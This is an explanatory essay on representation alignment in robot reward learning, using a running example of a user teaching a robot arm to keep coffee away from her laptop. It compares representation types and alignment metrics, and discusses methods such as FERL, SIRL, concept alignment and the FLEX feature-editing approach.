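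The robot can also have the wrong model of how Ana chooses. Suppose she sees two options, passing to the left or right of the laptop, but the robot considers ten nearly identical paths on the left and one on the right, where the arm passes slightly higher. If all 11 paths have the same reward, the noisily rational model predicts that she will go left 91 per cent of the time. If she goes right half the time, the robot can explain this only by giving the right-hand path a reward 2.3 points higher. It might conclude that she likes the extra height. Bobu and Peng suggest that robots should reinterpret a person's choices using the learned representation, so a better representation could help correct this error too.

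### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues compare four kinds of representation: raw input, feature sets such as FERL's, embeddings such as SIRL's, and graphs. A graph stores objects or steps of a task as nodes and the relations between them as links, as in "mug, on top of, table".

| Representation | What it may lack | Size | Ease of recovering the person's representation | Can people interpret it? |
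|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Nothing that the sensors record | Very large | Hard | No |
| Feature set | Features that nobody added | One dimension per feature | Easy if complete and small | Yes |
| Embedding without human labels | Whatever its substitute training task didn't need | Small; the designer chooses | Easy only if it captured the right information | Possibly, by its designer |
| Embedding with human labels | Less, if people gave enough labels | Small; the designer chooses | Easy only if it captured the right information | Possibly, by its designer |
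| Graph | Missing objects or relations | Grows up to the square of the number of nodes | Easy if complete and small | Yes |

Raw input illustrates why the formula limits F to linear conversions. The coordinates of the hand and laptop determine the distance between them, but no weighted sum of the coordinates equals that distance. A linear conversion therefore recovers the laptop feature badly, even though the raw input contains all the information about it.

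Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure gives better alignment but always requires human effort. A designer who avoids writing features still has to invent a substitute training task, such as reconstructing the input, and can choose a bad one. Graphs take the most work to build and maintain, since even 20 objects form 190 pairs that might need a link. The formula also doesn't apply directly to graphs, because someone must convert a graph into a list of numbers before a matrix can multiply it.

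### The few measured results

Bobu and colleagues found three studies that measured something close to alignment. In one, from 2022, Tucker, Zhou and Shah compared raw input with an embedding trained on human task data and substitute tasks. In the best case, the embedding was 60 per cent better aligned than the raw input.

The second study tested FERL against deep IRL. Bobu and colleagues report that feature sets had a third of the alignment error of raw input, and about the same error when the features were noisy. However, the study measured the distance between rewards, not representations, so it repeats the finding that FERL's rewards were more accurate. In the third study, SIRL's simulation, embeddings trained on enough answers to similarity questions usually beat both raw input and embeddings trained without human labels.

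An appendix replots the FERL and SIRL data with the new formula, setting λ to 0.0001 and using the designers' own features as the human representation. The main conclusions hold, though some differ in strength. The main text calls noisy feature sets comparable to raw input, but the appendix says only that the gap shrinks. The main text also says that embeddings that failed to separate the right information were significantly worse than raw input, but in the appendix they are level with it or slightly worse on the robot arm. The appendix does not recheck the 60 per cent figure.

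With λ at 0.0001, the penalty for 27 position coordinates is 0.0027, compared with 0.0003 for three features. The replotted FERL comparison therefore depends almost entirely on recovery error and hardly tests whether small representations are better. None of the three studies tested graph representations, and each shares at least one author with the review. The studies support the ranking of the other representations in a few simulated and tabletop tasks, but can't show how well any robot matches a real person's representation.

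### Measuring something nobody can observe

In a simulation, the designer writes φ_H, but a real person like Ana can't write hers out, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can collect similarity judgements, have people adjust an image or sound with a slider, one dimension at a time, or ask them to reproduce a rhythm repeatedly, each time copying the previous attempt, until the result reflects what they expect rhythms to be like. For some tasks, psychologists have already worked out the dimensions. Bobu and Peng give the example of emotions, which one well-studied scheme describes by how pleasant, intense and dominant they are. A designer could build those three dimensions into the robot.

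All these methods depend on which examples people see. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can appear to match people who rely on shape. A test in which the laptop never moves has the same weakness as feature traces recorded with the laptop in one place.

Representations also differ between people and change with attention, context and time. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages, in which numbers and kinship terms matched well but common actions much less so. This matters for robots because their tasks consist largely of common actions.

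Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning the robot with everything that any of its users represents, with each user separately, or with the combined representation first and then each individual. The combined representation grows as users add features. If Ana has three features and a neighbour shares them but adds distance from his face, the robot needs four dimensions, one of which is irrelevant to her. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) partly follows the third approach. It learns one encoder from a whole population's data because each user provides too few labels, and those are noisy. According to the paper, this is difficult because unlabelled movements don't indicate which features the encoder should preserve.

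### Whether a linear map is the right test

A linear F can be too strict. A robot that stores the square of Ana's height feature has the same information, because heights are never negative, but a linear F can't compute the square root. A linear F can also be too lenient. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that both encode signals A and B. One uses 99 per cent of its neurons for A and 1 per cent for B, and the other does the reverse. Linear regression can recover both signals from either system, so the two systems count as identical under this measure.

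Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, gives the opposite result. It measures the distance between every pair of examples in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. Suppose a robot's representation contains 99 copies of the height feature and one of closeness to the laptop. The squared distance between two states is then 99 if they differ by 1 in height, but only 1 if they differ by 1 in closeness. If Ana noticed both features equally, her distances would look quite different.

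The right test depends on how the robot uses its representation. If the robot learns a weighted sum, it can give the single copy of closeness to the laptop a large weight, so linear recovery is the better test. RAPL computes its reward from distances between embeddings, so the 99 copies would outweigh that single copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

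The formula also tests only whether the robot's numbers can reproduce Ana's. Testing whether Ana's can reproduce the robot's would detect irrelevant information directly, but the formula instead counts dimensions, which is a crude substitute. A single number can mix a relevant signal with an irrelevant one, and ten copies of height contain nothing irrelevant but still add 10λ to the penalty.

Bobu and colleagues admit that they have no practical method for maximising their score, because searching over all possible representations is intractable and the sum covers more states than anyone could test. They defend the formula as a standard for judging approximate methods and as a link to existing research on compressing representations. That seems fair, but the standard is less useful while researchers can choose λ, the units and the states themselves, because two of them could rank the same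 robots differently.

### Aligned representations and aligned behaviour

Muttenthaler and colleagues treat this problem as part of a wider field that includes neuroscience and cognitive science. They divide any study of alignment into five parts: the examples, the two systems, the measurements, the representations inferred from those measurements, and the function that compares them. Researchers may want to measure alignment, translate between two representations, or make them more alike. FERL and SIRL make the representations more alike, and F translates between them.

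*HARP-VLA* aligns a different pair of representations, those of human and robot videos. The representations of a hand video and a gripper video can match closely even if both videos show the mug passing over Ana's laptop.

Muttenthaler and colleagues, who include Bobu and Peng, caution that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods, and two systems with similar early representations can end up behaving differently. More alignment doesn't always help learning either. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship in which models with high or low alignment learned well from a few examples, and those in between did worse. If the same held for robots, a little teaching might make a robot worse at learning before further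 teaching made it better, but these experiments did not involve robots learning rewards.

### When the person lacks a concept

The argument for alignment is stronger when a robot has to infer what someone wants. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who always chooses a bakery over a fast-food restaurant if she thinks she can reach the bakery. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

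The proposed remedy is to infer two things together, her reward and her construal, which is the simplified picture of the world that she plans with:

P(reward, construal | path) is proportional to P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

Rane and colleagues tested this on three small mazes with passages that some simulated travellers didn't notice. In the hardest case, the traveller reached its preferred goal in only one maze, because the other two required a passage it hadn't noticed. A model that inferred only the reward gave high probability to the wrong goal, while the joint model identified the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal in this case, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier cases.

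People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint model (0.970) than with the reward-only model (0.757), but each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the comparison is weak. The hard case is more informative, because the two models make different predictions there and most people's answers match the joint model's. The researchers also specified in the joint model which concept a traveller might lack, whereas in a kitchen there could be thousands of such concepts.

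They support the argument with a bound on the value a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between the real and imagined worlds)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Mistaking a passage for a wall gives the largest possible mismatch, 2. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 in total discounted reward. The bound shows that the risk can grow with the mismatch, but it is too loose to estimate the loss in mazes like these.

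Ana could make Alice's mistake with the mug. If she doesn't know that the arm can reach behind her laptop, she may guide the mug over the laptop, and the robot will infer that she doesn't mind coffee there. A high alignment score wouldn't prevent this, because even if the robot recovers everything in her representation, it also needs to know which of the facts it knows are unknown to her.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the general claim that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. This claim fits poorly with the two sorting programs. A robot with almost any representation could also copy Ana's route in an unchanging kitchen. The claim is more convincing when the robot must infer from her route what she would want elsewhere, which is the purpose of reward learning.

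### Letting people inspect and correct the robot

A robot's estimate of β can't always separate misalignment from clumsy teaching, so Bobu and colleagues also want people to be able to detect misalignment. Watching the robot is the simplest way, but its behaviour rarely reveals the cause, and Ana may notice a problem only after the coffee has spilled. If the arm passes over the laptop, she can't tell whether the robot lacks the relevant feature, gives it too little weight or has the laptop's position wrong.

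Coloured maps of a learned feature let Ana check it before the robot moves. In another approach, a person does a task while looking at a display based on the robot's representation. For example, Ana could steer a simulated arm through a scene that shows only what the representation has kept. If the laptop is missing from the picture, she will steer over it, which exposes the gap without her having to name it. The test doesn't expose irrelevant features, because extra detail in the picture wouldn't change her route.

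For AI systems in general, *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) says the main advantage of working with representations is that they can be examined directly, but notes that current methods mostly detect concepts researchers already know. These methods may also measure concepts that hardly affect the system's task performance. Ana could confirm that the robot represents her laptop without thinking to check whether it also represents the candle.

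Once she finds a fault, she needs a way to correct it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits a feature set in response to spoken or written complaints. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three changes:

1. If no existing feature covers the complaint, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
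2. It infers a broader purpose, such as protecting electronics, and rewrites the feature to include phones and other devices.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The second change corrects a fault that is easy to miss with the alignment formula. If Ana means all electronics but the robot avoids only laptops, it still scores perfectly on any set of scenes in which the laptop is the only device.

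In simulated grid worlds, the researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The add-only method scored 1.00 when adding a feature was enough, 0.95 when the only fault was an irrelevant feature, and 0.59 when a feature was too narrow. The small loss from one irrelevant feature suggests a small λ for such tasks. But the method also scored 0.59 when one feature was missing and another was irrelevant, so the effects of separate faults don't simply add up.

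The paper reports consistently higher rewards for FLEX than for other editing methods, including in a study with people's own corrections and a real robot. Removing features is the riskiest of the three changes. Ana's complaint about the laptop doesn't show that she no longer cares about the bowl, just as her explanation for choosing path B didn't show that she was indifferent to height. If the language model wrongly guesses that she has stopped caring about the bowl, the correction adds a missing feature but removes one she still needs.

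### When the robot knows more

So far, Ana's representation has been the standard for the robot to match. Bobu and colleagues recognise that the robot may know something useful that she doesn't. It might see a tool hidden from her view, or know a use for one that she hasn't thought of. The alignment score does not increase for such knowledge. If the robot's camera detects a candle hidden from Ana behind the laptop, including the candle feature lowers the score by λ because it doesn't help to recover her representation.

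Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot teach the person by showing her scenes labelled with its own estimates. The two could then take turns, each supplying what the other lacks, until they share a representation that neither had at the start. Bobu and colleagues suggest this as future research and haven't tested it. The idea fits the conclusion of the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which describes alignment as a repeated, two-way process that needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life.

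Teaching Ana about the candle would also change how the robot should interpret her earlier demonstrations. They may have passed close to the flame because she hadn't seen it. If the robot assumes she had, it will conclude that she doesn't mind passing close to the flame, so it has to discount what those demonstrations imply about the candle or ask her to demonstrate the task again.
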